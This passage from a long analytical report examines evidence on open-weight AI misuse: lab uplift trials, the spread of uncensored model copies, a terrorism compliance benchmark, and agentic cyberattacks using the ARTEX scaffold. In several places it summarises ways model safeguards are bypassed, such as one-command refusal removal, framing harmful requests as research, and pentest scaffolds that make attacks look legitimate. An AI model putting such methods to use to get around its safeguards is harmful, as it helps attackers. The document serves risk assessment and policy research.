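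After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. This estimate suggests that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that gain applied independently to each of three tasks, the chance of completing all three would nearly triple. But in the same analysis, the estimated gain for the three core tasks together was only a factor of 1.3, so there is no sign of such compounding in the data.

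These results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the participants without models taught themselves to do it, much as Jia and colleagues would predict. Videos helped them considerably, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, even though participants were given every material and didn't have to work in secret.

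### Wrong advice as a cause of failure

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to check whether a lack of manual skill explained the low completion rate. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), concentrates on the DNA task, which begins with a design decision that people can make entirely at a computer.

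The original count made failure at the bench look more common than it was. In the group with models, it showed 60 people requesting materials for this task, 56 of them requesting the right ones, and only 12 finishing. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that many participants had ordered several components, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a design in their last attempt that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

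The models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 people had started from a workable design and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a good design may also have been better at lab work, and it covers only one of three tasks. Still, a good part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a lack of correct information.

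Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They think a new trial with current models could find more uplift. Their analysis also weakens the claim that benchmarks measure only things that don't limit people's success. The quality of the written advice was one of the limits in this task, and fine-tuning could in principle improve it.

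### Trials on computers and on paper

Models have helped people far more in trials where the task is to produce an answer on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments hard questions and programming problems from eight sets of tasks. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

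The study's headline result was that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The effect is large either way, but as in the invented example, accuracy remained low in absolute terms, with people who had models still getting more than four in five answers wrong.

Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, for example, beginners with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and beginners without models 5.1%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give beginners ample time, so the scores don't show that a beginner with a model is as capable as a virologist.

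Models did not help on one set of tasks, a long virology exercise in which participants without models did slightly better (58.2% against 53.4%). Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the scientific paper on which the exercise was based, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, since nobody had to find the key source. The exercise had other flaws, including a missing part of the instructions, but their explanation is plausible. If it is right, some of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding information quickly, which would help an attacker less if they already had the right documents.

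A third study doesn't fit the conclusion that models help on a computer but not in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. One group used only the internet, another used an unreleased model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

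Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Yet the specialists rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biological plans as expert-level or better, so a model can evidently produce expert-quality text without making the average plan much better.

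The standard is strict. A model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would not meet it, so a finding of no material uplift does not rule out some real help. It is still striking that a purely written exercise, far larger than Zhang and colleagues' study, found so little uplift in biology.

The kind of task seems to explain the results better than whether people did it on a computer. Zhang and colleagues mostly asked separate questions with definite answers, which models could often answer better alone than beginners could with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2% and beginners using models scored 25.3%. The participants' main job was to recognise a good answer and pass it on. An attack plan or a laboratory project consists of many linked decisions, and a beginner who doesn't notice one bad answer carries the mistake into the decisions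 that follow. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that experts can judge a model's advice and ask better questions, while beginners often can't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about medicine in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, noting that models' nearly perfect scores on licensing exams may not carry over when ordinary people use them for advice.

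Laboratory work adds difficulties because text teaches hand movements poorly and a participant may wait days to find out that an early step went wrong. The two kinds of trial also count success differently. A person who completes most of the core sequence still counts as a failure in Hong and colleagues' main outcome, whereas each correct answer on a question set adds to the score.

### What the trials imply for fine-tuned open weights

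None of the three studies describes giving participants a maliciously fine-tuned model. Hong and colleagues came closest to removing refusals, because their models ran without the separate safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous exchanges, but nobody had trained the models to be better at the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. For tasks like theirs, removing refusals from an open-weight model might therefore add little to what people could already get from closed models in 2025.

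The laboratory trial is still informative about gpt-oss. OpenAI's retrained version was at best about level with o3 in biology, and participants in the trial could use o3 along with several other models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A beginner who downloaded the retrained gpt-oss would probably have done no better than those participants, unless OpenAI's training on faulty protocols helped in some way that the benchmarks missed. Anyone who relied on its benchmark scores would have overestimated what a beginner could do with it.

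The same reasoning doesn't work for the open-weight models of late 2026. They trail the best closed models by months rather than a year and a half, so they are well ahead of anything the participants had. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the effect of better tools built around a model, or "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase they take from Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss.

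Participants also left much of the models' capability unused. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Those who used models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so telling people to use them more might not have helped. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that a trial measures a model's ability combined with the user's ability to draw on it, and that other people can take months to build the tools that make a model more useful. Both are reasons to think the trial understates the uplift a more practised user could get, although Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate real effects overall.

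Other features of the trial, however, made success easier than it would be in a real project. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, and the participants had no need for secrecy. A beginner working alone would have to manage all of this, so the 5% or 6% completion rate probably overstates how many could finish such a project. The trial may therefore overstate a person's absolute chance of success with a given model while understating how much the model improves that chance.

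Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. In the five-step example, a trained biologist with good contacts might have a 90% chance at each of the three steps that the model doesn't affect. The same improvement at the other two steps would then raise the chance of success from 4.4% to 39%. This is still a ninefold rise, but it adds 35 percentage points, compared with five for the beginner. Trained biologists would probably improve less at those two steps because they have less to learn, and there are far fewer of them than beginners. How these effects balance is unknown because most trials have studied beginners. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

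Automation could reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the instruments, so the person making the request needs less practical skill. However, people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns, and its developers demonstrated it only on DNA and similar molecules, not on living cells. As Turner says, the work doesn't establish that beginners could do anything dangerous with it. If such laboratories become common and accept outside orders carelessly, a model's written ability would matter more, and an MFT test would come closer to measuring the chance of a finished result.

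A large uplift in the laboratory need not produce an equally large increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which models multiplied success by five. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The likelihood would double if beginners accounted for a quarter of the original risk and the risk from them rose fivefold while everything else stayed the same. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and their numbers are judgments rather than measurements.

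Trials like this are too slow to settle a release decision. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker benchmarks that companies rely on in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a company could strengthen the safeguards on a closed model already in use. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners make biological weapons.

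Righetti acknowledges that this plan fails for releases that nobody can reverse. Amazon's trial shows the difficulty. After finding radiological uplift, the company trained the model against it and updated its content filter, and a repeat of the test then found no result above the thresholds. If Amazon had published the weights, users could have removed the filter and tried to train the protection away. For an open-weight release, the result from before such fixes is more relevant, and a developer needs it before publishing the weights.

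## Modified copies and recorded misuse after release

Amazon could respond to a worrying trial because it still controlled its model. After a developer publishes the weights, other people decide how to modify and use them. The modified copies they have published so far, and the harm that investigators have traced to AI, provide evidence that no test before release can.

### How many modified copies there are

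In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. They found 3,471 such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had repackaged these as 8,164 compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer.

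For 22 months, developers published about 89 originals a month. Then, in late 2025, a free tool let users remove a model's refusals with a single command, and over the next four and a half months developers published an average of about 338 originals a month. The number of accounts publishing such models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Removing a model's refusals is fast and cheap. Modified versions of large models have appeared within days of the original release. In 2023, one processor and less than $200 were enough to cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1%. Researchers have since reported targeted removal of refusals in Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. However, removal gets harder as models grow and can damage their performance.

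The totals are less alarming than they look. Garcia and colleagues counted pages on the site, not distinct models, and used a language model to sort them without measuring its accuracy. About 41% of the entries are for models with 3 to 8 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of gpt-oss-120b. Such models are popular because they run on a laptop, and most probably have few dangerous capabilities that removing refusals would expose.

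### What a copy without refusals will do

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, published a pilot benchmark in July 2026 that included two such copies. It asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each request was a single text prompt, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal.

The two copies without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and around a third gave help beyond what a web search would return. In 15% of answers, the model opened with a warning or refusal and then supplied the content anyway.

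Models complied 17% of the time when the prompt stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when it gave research as the reason for the same request. Someone willing to lie therefore gains less from a modified copy than a comparison of 100% with 17% suggests, and retries would probably narrow the gap further. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public information, and at least 13 of those models still had their safeguards.

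The benchmark covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had listed, and two modified copies are a very small sample. A model that answers every question may also answer many of them wrongly. The results show that refusal removal works, but not that it makes a model more capable than the version a tester would already have measured.

### How many copies add dangerous skill

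A competent MFT test starts by removing the model's refusals, so a copy modified only to stop refusing should score no higher than the tester's version. A copy can exceed the tested capability only if someone adds skills that the tester did not.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 Hugging Face models that lacked effective safeguards. They used the developers' descriptions to work out how almost all of them had been made.

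| What the developer did | Models |
|---|---|
| Compressed an existing model | 8,647 |
| Trained or fine-tuned a model | 1,620 |
| Merged two or more models | 744 |
| Removed refusals without training | 548 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the number of models with a known origin, so a few models presumably appear twice. The total also includes models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most popular of all, with almost 20 million downloads.

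Compression makes a model easier to run but doesn't add skill. Training is the most likely way to add skill, and about 14% of the models were made this way, but much of that training had other aims. Of the 637 models whose developers listed their data, 183 were trained on ordinary data with the refusals removed. The other 454 were trained on harmful content, which includes hate speech and erotica as well as malicious code. Only 413 of the 11,598 models were advertised as able to help with hacking, while more than eight times as many were advertised for sexual role-play.

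A model may lack the ability it is advertised for. Lin and colleagues measured how often a sample of the models answered harmful questions and how harmful the answers were. The models without safeguards answered 69% of the time, compared with 23% for models that still had them. This confirms the classification but doesn't show whether a model advertised for hacking is any better at it than the original.

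Nobody knows how many modified copies are more capable than a good MFT test would find. The number is probably small, because most copies are repackaged versions of other copies and few of their makers appear to have wanted dangerous capabilities. But the eventual maximum capability depends on the most capable copy, so one successful effort by a well-resourced team would be enough to make a test an underestimate.

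The programs that people build around these models may matter more than the changes to the weights. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend a model without safeguards, and they classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The collection included 257 security tools and nine malware generators. The malicious part came from the instructions, the connected tools and the interface, and the developers had not changed the model any further. These additions are scaffolds, which OpenAI kept simple when it tested gpt-oss.

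### Skill added by accident

Both counts covered only models that someone had labelled or built as uncensored. They would miss models that companies and researchers have trained for legitimate scientific or security work, which are the copies most likely to exceed the results of an MFT test.

A security firm that trains a model to find flaws in its customers' software also makes it better at finding flaws in other software. METR's biology start-up is a similar case. Such organisations have money, specialist data and a commercial reason to keep improving the model, while most hobbyists who remove refusals have none of these.

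One person can add the skill and another can remove the refusals. A company could publish a capable biology model, a hobbyist could strip its safeguards as a matter of routine, and a third person could compress the result. People already combine each other's work like this. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play model that its maker had merged from six others over three stages. This route to greater danger is plausible but undocumented in biology, though the controlled training experiments in cybersecurity show that gains of the necessary size are possible.

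A developer's test before release could cover a specialised version of the model only by imitating the later training. Testing the specialised version before it is released would be easier, but the company that made it would have to do so, and it may not think it is releasing a dangerous model.

### How one team's work reaches many people

Using a modified copy takes much less skill than making one. Garcia and colleagues report that many people remove safeguards, while a few large accounts repackage the modified models. Other people made about 1,800 compressed versions of one producer's 192 modified models. Three accounts made 52% of all compressed versions, and the largest of them takes requests from the public.

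This system makes copies hard to withdraw. One of the three accounts, which had published 936 compressed versions, later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Garcia and colleagues report that copies persist elsewhere. They think acting against the few large repackaging accounts would have more effect than acting against individual producers, although it could not reach files people had already downloaded.

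Beginners can get help or use a model that someone else hosts. On underground forums, Lin and colleagues found experienced users giving newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own versions of commercial criminal services. They also found 52 web applications that run on models without safeguards. One commercial service hosts such a model and charges $0.20 per million tokens, so its customers need neither a powerful computer nor knowledge of fine-tuning. Unlike a private copy, a hosted service has an operator who could watch for abuse.

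The effect on harm depends on how widely the best copy spreads. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 ordinary users and five well-resourced actors, the test implied 1.1 expected successes and the actual figure was 0.3. Ten of the ordinary users make an attempt. Suppose somebody publishes a copy as good as the tester's version, and it gives anyone who uses it the 10% chance of success that the test implied.

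If the copy reaches a quarter of those ten people, expected successes rise from 0.3 to about 0.5. The calculation based on the test overstates the number of successes unless the copy reaches about 89% of them. That threshold falls to 42% if the well-resourced group publishes its own better version and it gives anyone who uses it a 20% chance of success.

That kind of reach is still uncertain for the most capable models because they are so hard to run. Garcia and colleagues' results suggest that such obstacles matter, since the number of applications grew with how easy models were to install and not with how many had been uploaded. A hosted service offering a frontier model without safeguards would remove much of this obstacle.

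### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cybersecurity provides the fullest recent record of misuse, and much of it involves a program called ARTEX. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes ARTEX, released in July 2026, as an open-source system for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX is a scaffold that works with whichever model the user connects. Its agents can carry out an intrusion, from the first exploration to the theft of data, with little human involvement.

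Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. gHale (2026) reports in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* that the FBI traced malicious use back to at least August, against targets that included manufacturers, banks, energy companies and hospitals. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike connected ARTEX to the attacks by recovering ARTEX files and session histories from the attackers' machines. On 21 October, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in an attack through a software supplier.

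Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the wider pattern on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because of widely available frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to models over the internet.

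The NCSC also stressed that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The frameworks were faster and cheaper than people working without such tools, and they searched more exhaustively. They also made a lot of noise on a network, so for now they are easy to detect.

On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) of cyberattack campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The title follows a White House order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The FBI treats ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the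 attackers or the agencies they had targeted. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither agency gave figures that could be used to estimate the damage.

The scaffold proved as hard to withdraw as a set of weights. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 2,557 systems that had hosted it, of which 1,608 were still live and open to the public. The ARTEX developers' GitHub page came down on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the page came down. Some of these panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. The makers of a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, also stopped publishing it after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according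 to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

### Which models the attackers used

Vehent says the ARTEX campaigns ran on mid-tier open-weight models and needed neither a frontier model nor an unknown software flaw. The NCSC is less specific, naming both open models and illegal resellers without saying how many attackers used each. The FBI's warning describes the frameworks and the traces they leave on a network but does not identify the models the frameworks use.

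It is not publicly known whether any of the attackers had fine-tuned their models. They may have had no reason to, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 showed little resistance to hacking tasks even as released. A framework built for authorised testing also makes such tasks appear legitimate to a model.

If Vehent is right, the attacks are a problem for both sides' arguments. Those who worry that tests understate risk have focused on what a determined expert could eventually get out of the best weights. But these attackers apparently did widespread damage with a downloaded scaffold and models well below the frontier. A higher estimate of eventual maximum capability would not have predicted that.

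But the attacks also weaken the case that a release is harmless if it gives attackers no new capability. Better automation can increase expected harm by raising the number of people who try and the number of targets each can attack, even if the hardest attack anyone can manage stays the same. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) concludes that such frameworks lower the skill an attacker needs. The NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals. An MFT test that reports only the hardest task a model can finish tends to understate this kind of harm.

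How much of the harm to blame on open weights depends on what else attackers could have used. If resold access to a closed model would have served an attacker equally well, the marginal risk from the open model was small. But Vehent points out that closing accounts does not stop attackers who run a model on their own machines.

### Harm traced to particular weights

The evidence about open weights is much firmer for image generation. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces non-consensual sexual images of real people mainly to the first generation of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. Later versions whose developers had filtered sexual material out of the training data were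 used less for sexual content.

The harm here came from modified copies of particular models that their developers could not recall. Testing only the models as released would have badly understated it. The comparison between versions also suggests that a developer's choices before release can affect harm for years, though users may also have preferred the older models for other reasons.

These cases do not apply directly to biology or hacking, because the image itself is the harm. Its maker doesn't have to culture a virus or get past a network's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted this exception when they argued that most harm depends on the setting. Image abuse spread widely where no difficult step remained after the model's output, which supports both their account of bottlenecks and the warnings about modified copies.

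### The biological record

Nothing comparable to the autumn's cyberattacks has happened in biology. Biological attacks were already rare before language models existed, and the known cases suggest that skill and access mattered a great deal. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it tried to use biological agents in the early 1990s, but those agents caused no known deaths. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them.

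Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used an AI system as an operational assistant. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. The figures don't show that AI caused the deaths or that the attackers would have failed without it, and they don't separate open-weight models from closed ones.

It is tempting to treat the lack of a biological disaster as evidence that the tests overstate harm. A short calculation shows how weak that evidence is. If disasters occur independently at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

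P(none) = e^(−λT)

The table applies this to two periods ending in early December 2026, using invented rates. One begins with the release of gpt-oss, 16 months earlier, and the other with the release of GLM-5.3's weights, less than four months earlier.

| True rate of disasters | Chance of none in 16 months | Chance of none in 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One in 20 years | 94% | 98% |
| Three in 20 years | 82% | 95% |
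| Ten in 20 years | 51% | 85% |

Even if open-weight models had made disasters ten times as frequent, there would have been about an even chance of seeing none since gpt-oss came out. At 95% confidence, 16 months without a disaster rule out only rates above about 2.2 a year, far more than almost anyone fears. The calculation also ignores the time biological projects take. Someone who began one when GLM-5.3 came out might still be in the early stages.

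The quiet period counts against the most extreme prediction, that any capable open release would soon lead to catastrophe, but it provides very little evidence about whether a release has doubled or tripled a small risk.

### What goes unrecorded

Even frequent kinds of misuse leave an incomplete record. An incident involving modified weights enters the statistics only if somebody detects the attack, recognises that the attacker used AI, and identifies the model. With H as the number of real incidents, the expected number on record is:

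R = H × d × a × m

Here d is the share of incidents that anyone detects, a is the share of those in which investigators recognise the use of AI, and m is the share of those in which they identify the weights. Suppose attackers use modified copies in 1,000 incidents, and d, a and m are 20%, 25% and 10%. The public record would contain five cases. If the number of incidents doubled while attackers got better at avoiding detection, so that d fell to 10%, the record would still contain five.

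Identifying which weights were used in a case of misuse is especially hard. A person who runs a model at home leaves no account or log with any company. Casper and colleagues describe techniques for tracing a modified model back to the one it came from, but some require the weights, and a victim usually has only network records. CrowdStrike learned as much as it did about the South Korean attacks because it obtained files from the attackers' side.

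Some misuse of open weights would be recorded as misuse of closed models. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one. If they then exploited those weaknesses, the closed model's operator would record the incident, but the open model's role would probably remain unknown.

The cases that investigators do find are not typical either. One sign of ARTEX that the FBI tells defenders to look for is the tool's name, which some attackers left in their network traffic and file names. Check Point could study control panels because their owners had left them open to the internet. Both methods are good at finding careless attackers. They are much less likely to find a skilled group that trained its own model, hid its activity and chose its targets carefully, which is the kind of attacker an MFT test is meant to imitate.

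Errors can also inflate the record. High speed and rapid changes to failed requests suggest an AI agent, but ordinary automated tools can be fast too. Once an agency has published a warning about ARTEX, more people look for it and report it. Security companies have an incentive to present threats as new because this brings them customers. Even if AI-assisted attacks increase, some may be ones that the same people would otherwise have carried out by hand.

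Reports also lag behind events. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials were still saying experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the large number of newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. A judgement about marginal risk based on the incidents known at the start of November would have needed revising by the end of the month.

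### Which claims the record supports

The sceptics' account of harm fits much of what investigators have found. Attackers relied on familiar weaknesses that good practice would have fixed, and large biological attacks remain rare. Most modified copies seem to add no dangerous skill, so a competent MFT test already covers them. No public case shows an attacker getting more out of a set of weights than a careful tester had.

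That last point is weaker than it sounds, because few developers have published a careful test to compare with, and an attacker who exceeded the capability found in one would be among the hardest to detect. The record therefore cannot support the stronger sceptical claim that tests overstate the maximum capability modified models will eventually reach.

Those who think the tests understate risk have good evidence that modified models spread. Safeguards are removed within days, people who lack the skill to remove them can download the result, and both weights and scaffolds remain available after their makers withdraw them. What an ordinary user could do alone is therefore an unreliable guide to that user's capability. Their claim about well-resourced actors greatly improving published weights rests on the training experiments and on reasoning about incentives, because the incident record so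 far neither confirms it nor gives much reason to doubt it.

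## Studies that could tell the two positions apart

Researchers would need more than better incident records to settle the dispute. They would have to keep attacking the same weights as methods improve to see whether MFT tests understate eventual maximum capability. They would also have to find out what people manage to do with a modified model, and how many try, to see whether the tests overstate harm. Seven kinds of study would together cover most of this.

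### Retesting old weights

A tester could attack the same published weights every six months with the best methods then available and compare each score with the one from release. If scores hardly rose across many models, the release tests would have come close to measuring the models' maximum capability, at least over the period studied. Large, continuing rises would show that the tests understate it.

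The main difficulty is that benchmark answers leak. The published weights never change, so newly leaked answers can only reach the model through the attack. The fine-tuning data may contain published solutions, a newer teacher model may have memorised them, or the model may find them on the web through its scaffold. To detect this, the tester keeps the modified copy from release day. At each retest, the tester writes new private tasks and runs both the old copy and the newly attacked version on them.

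The table uses invented scores for a model that reached 40% on a public benchmark at release.

| Months after release | Public tasks, current attack | New private tasks, release-day copy | New private tasks, current attack | Genuine gain | Gain on public tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 39% | 43% | 4 points | 3 points |
| 12 | 58% | 41% | 49% | 8 points | 10 points |
| 18 | 66% | 40% | 52% | 12 points | 14 points |

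The genuine gain is the difference between the two scores on the private tasks. Running the old copy on them corrects for small differences in difficulty between the sets. The last column is the total rise on the public benchmark minus the genuine gain. Some of this remainder may come from practice on tasks of the same form rather than from leaked answers, but either way it doesn't carry over to new problems.

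Suppose the developer had set its danger threshold at 50%. Adding the genuine gain to the release score gives 44%, 48% and 52%, so the model crosses the threshold between 12 and 18 months after release. Anyone who looked only at the public benchmark would have thought it crossed within the first year.

Chance also affects the measured gains. If each private set has 200 tasks, the new version might solve 30 that the old copy failed and fail six that the old copy solved. The 95% confidence interval for that 12-point gain would run from about 6 to 18 points, but the 4-point gain at six months could be due to chance.

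The tester should also attack the best newer open-weight model in the same way. If that model scores 70% on the private tasks after 18 months, the old weights add nothing for an attacker who can run the newer ones. The release test would then have understated eventual maximum capability by about 12 points, but not marginal risk at that date.

Running the cybersecurity tests is affordable. UK AISI and Irregular reported a cost of about $10 per long attempt, so 12 attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost about $24,000, and the three sets of scores for each retest would cost about $72,000. Training would add anywhere from tens of dollars to the millions that OpenAI assumed. Specialists would also have to write 200 new tasks for each retest, which could easily cost more than running them.

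Researchers have already done parts of this. Japan's AI Safety Institute scored GLM-5.2 again with better settings, and Yang and colleagues applied a new training method to an existing Qwen model, though neither repeated a developer's MFT test. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest after a material change in training data, methods, architecture, tools or type of release. Those triggers mostly concern the developer's own changes, so they could miss a better attack that somebody else invents, which retesting on a fixed schedule would catch.

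### Forecasts and thresholds published in advance

Before testing, a developer could publish its danger thresholds and a forecast range for the model's eventual maximum capability, such as an 80% chance that the best score within two years will fall between 40% and 55%. Later retests would show how accurate these forecasts were. If scores were repeatedly above the forecast ranges, developers would be underestimating what others can get out of their models. Scores repeatedly below the ranges would suggest that developers allow too much for later improvement.

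Checking whether the forecasts are well calibrated would take many releases. If they are, about 16 out of 20 80% ranges should contain the actual result. If only ten did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, provided the forecasts were independent. They wouldn't be fully so, because one new attack could raise the scores of many models at once.

Publishing thresholds and statements about attackers in advance would mainly take staff time, though a developer's own model might then cross a threshold it had published. Zhang compares such statements to the pre-analysis plans that researchers in medicine and economics write before a trial so that they can't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance, but it didn't publish them.

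Without such commitments, people can fit almost any event to the view they already hold. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026, Lambert (2026) noted reports that cyber responders were under strain and thought this looked like the system working. Someone more worried about open weights could cite the same strain as evidence of harm.

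### The same attack with less money and skill

OpenAI's test shows what experts with a large budget could do with gpt-oss. To learn how much of that is within reach of weaker attackers, several teams could attack one set of weights with different amounts of money, data and experience. A simple summary is the share of the experts' improvement that a weaker team achieves:

Share = (weaker team's score − score after refusal removal) / (experts' score − score after refusal removal)

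If removing refusals alone gives a score of 30%, experts reach 50% and a team of hobbyists reaches 34%, the hobbyists achieved a fifth of the experts' improvement. A low share would support the claim that expert tests overstate capability in most actors' hands, and a high share would count against it. If the experts' score were still rising at the largest budget, the test would also understate the model's eventual maximum capability. The share means little when the experts gained almost nothing, as with gpt-oss in cybersecurity.

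Casper and colleagues give a reason to measure the whole curve. With enough training on enough data, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack harder. How much effort an attack takes is therefore more informative than whether it eventually worked.

Even with only three levels for each of Zhang's six attributes, there are 729 possible attacker profiles, so testers would have to pick a few realistic ones. Tse and colleagues' four tiers are a reasonable start. Where possible, the teams should be real hobbyists or professionals, because an expert pretending to be a beginner still knows which mistakes to avoid.

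Attacks range in cost from tens of dollars to millions. Thinking Machines offers researchers grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits, which would cover the lower and middle budgets. One of its suggested topics is how safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data or effort. The experiments described earlier varied computing and data, but they provide much less evidence about differences in skill.

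### Testing the copies people download

An outside group could run the developer's release benchmarks on the most popular modified copies of the model. If none scored higher than the developer's own modified version, the malicious fine-tuning test would have accounted for the capabilities of the copies in wide use. If even one clearly scored higher, that would prove the test understated the highest capability the model could eventually reach.

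Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, puts the number of open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards at about 7,000. If testers picked 300 of them at random and none exceeded the developer's score, up to about 1%, or 70 models, could still exceed it. Testers should therefore also include copies that companies or researchers have trained for security or biology, even if few people download them.

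Screening 300 copies once on each of 20 cybersecurity tasks would cost about $60,000, at $10 per attempt. Testers could then examine the best performers more thoroughly. Screening for biology would be harder because some of the most useful benchmarks are unpublished, and developers would have to share them under strict conditions.

Tech Against Terrorism has made a start by including two model copies without safeguards in its pilot. But the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* says the benchmark compares models' willingness to help and the operational uplift they give. It treats capability as the upper limit on the threat, and willingness as the critical variable within that limit. To check a malicious fine-tuning test, researchers need to know whether modifying a model has increased its capability.

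### A trial with four groups

A randomised trial could give people either web search alone, the released model, a version without refusals, or a version with full capability training. The comparison between the last two groups would matter most, because it would show whether capability training that raises a model's test score also helps people finish a task. If the fully trained model scored much higher but its users did no better, the higher score would overstate what those people could do. If their success rose with the score, sceptics would find it harder to dismiss the score as irrelevant to harm.

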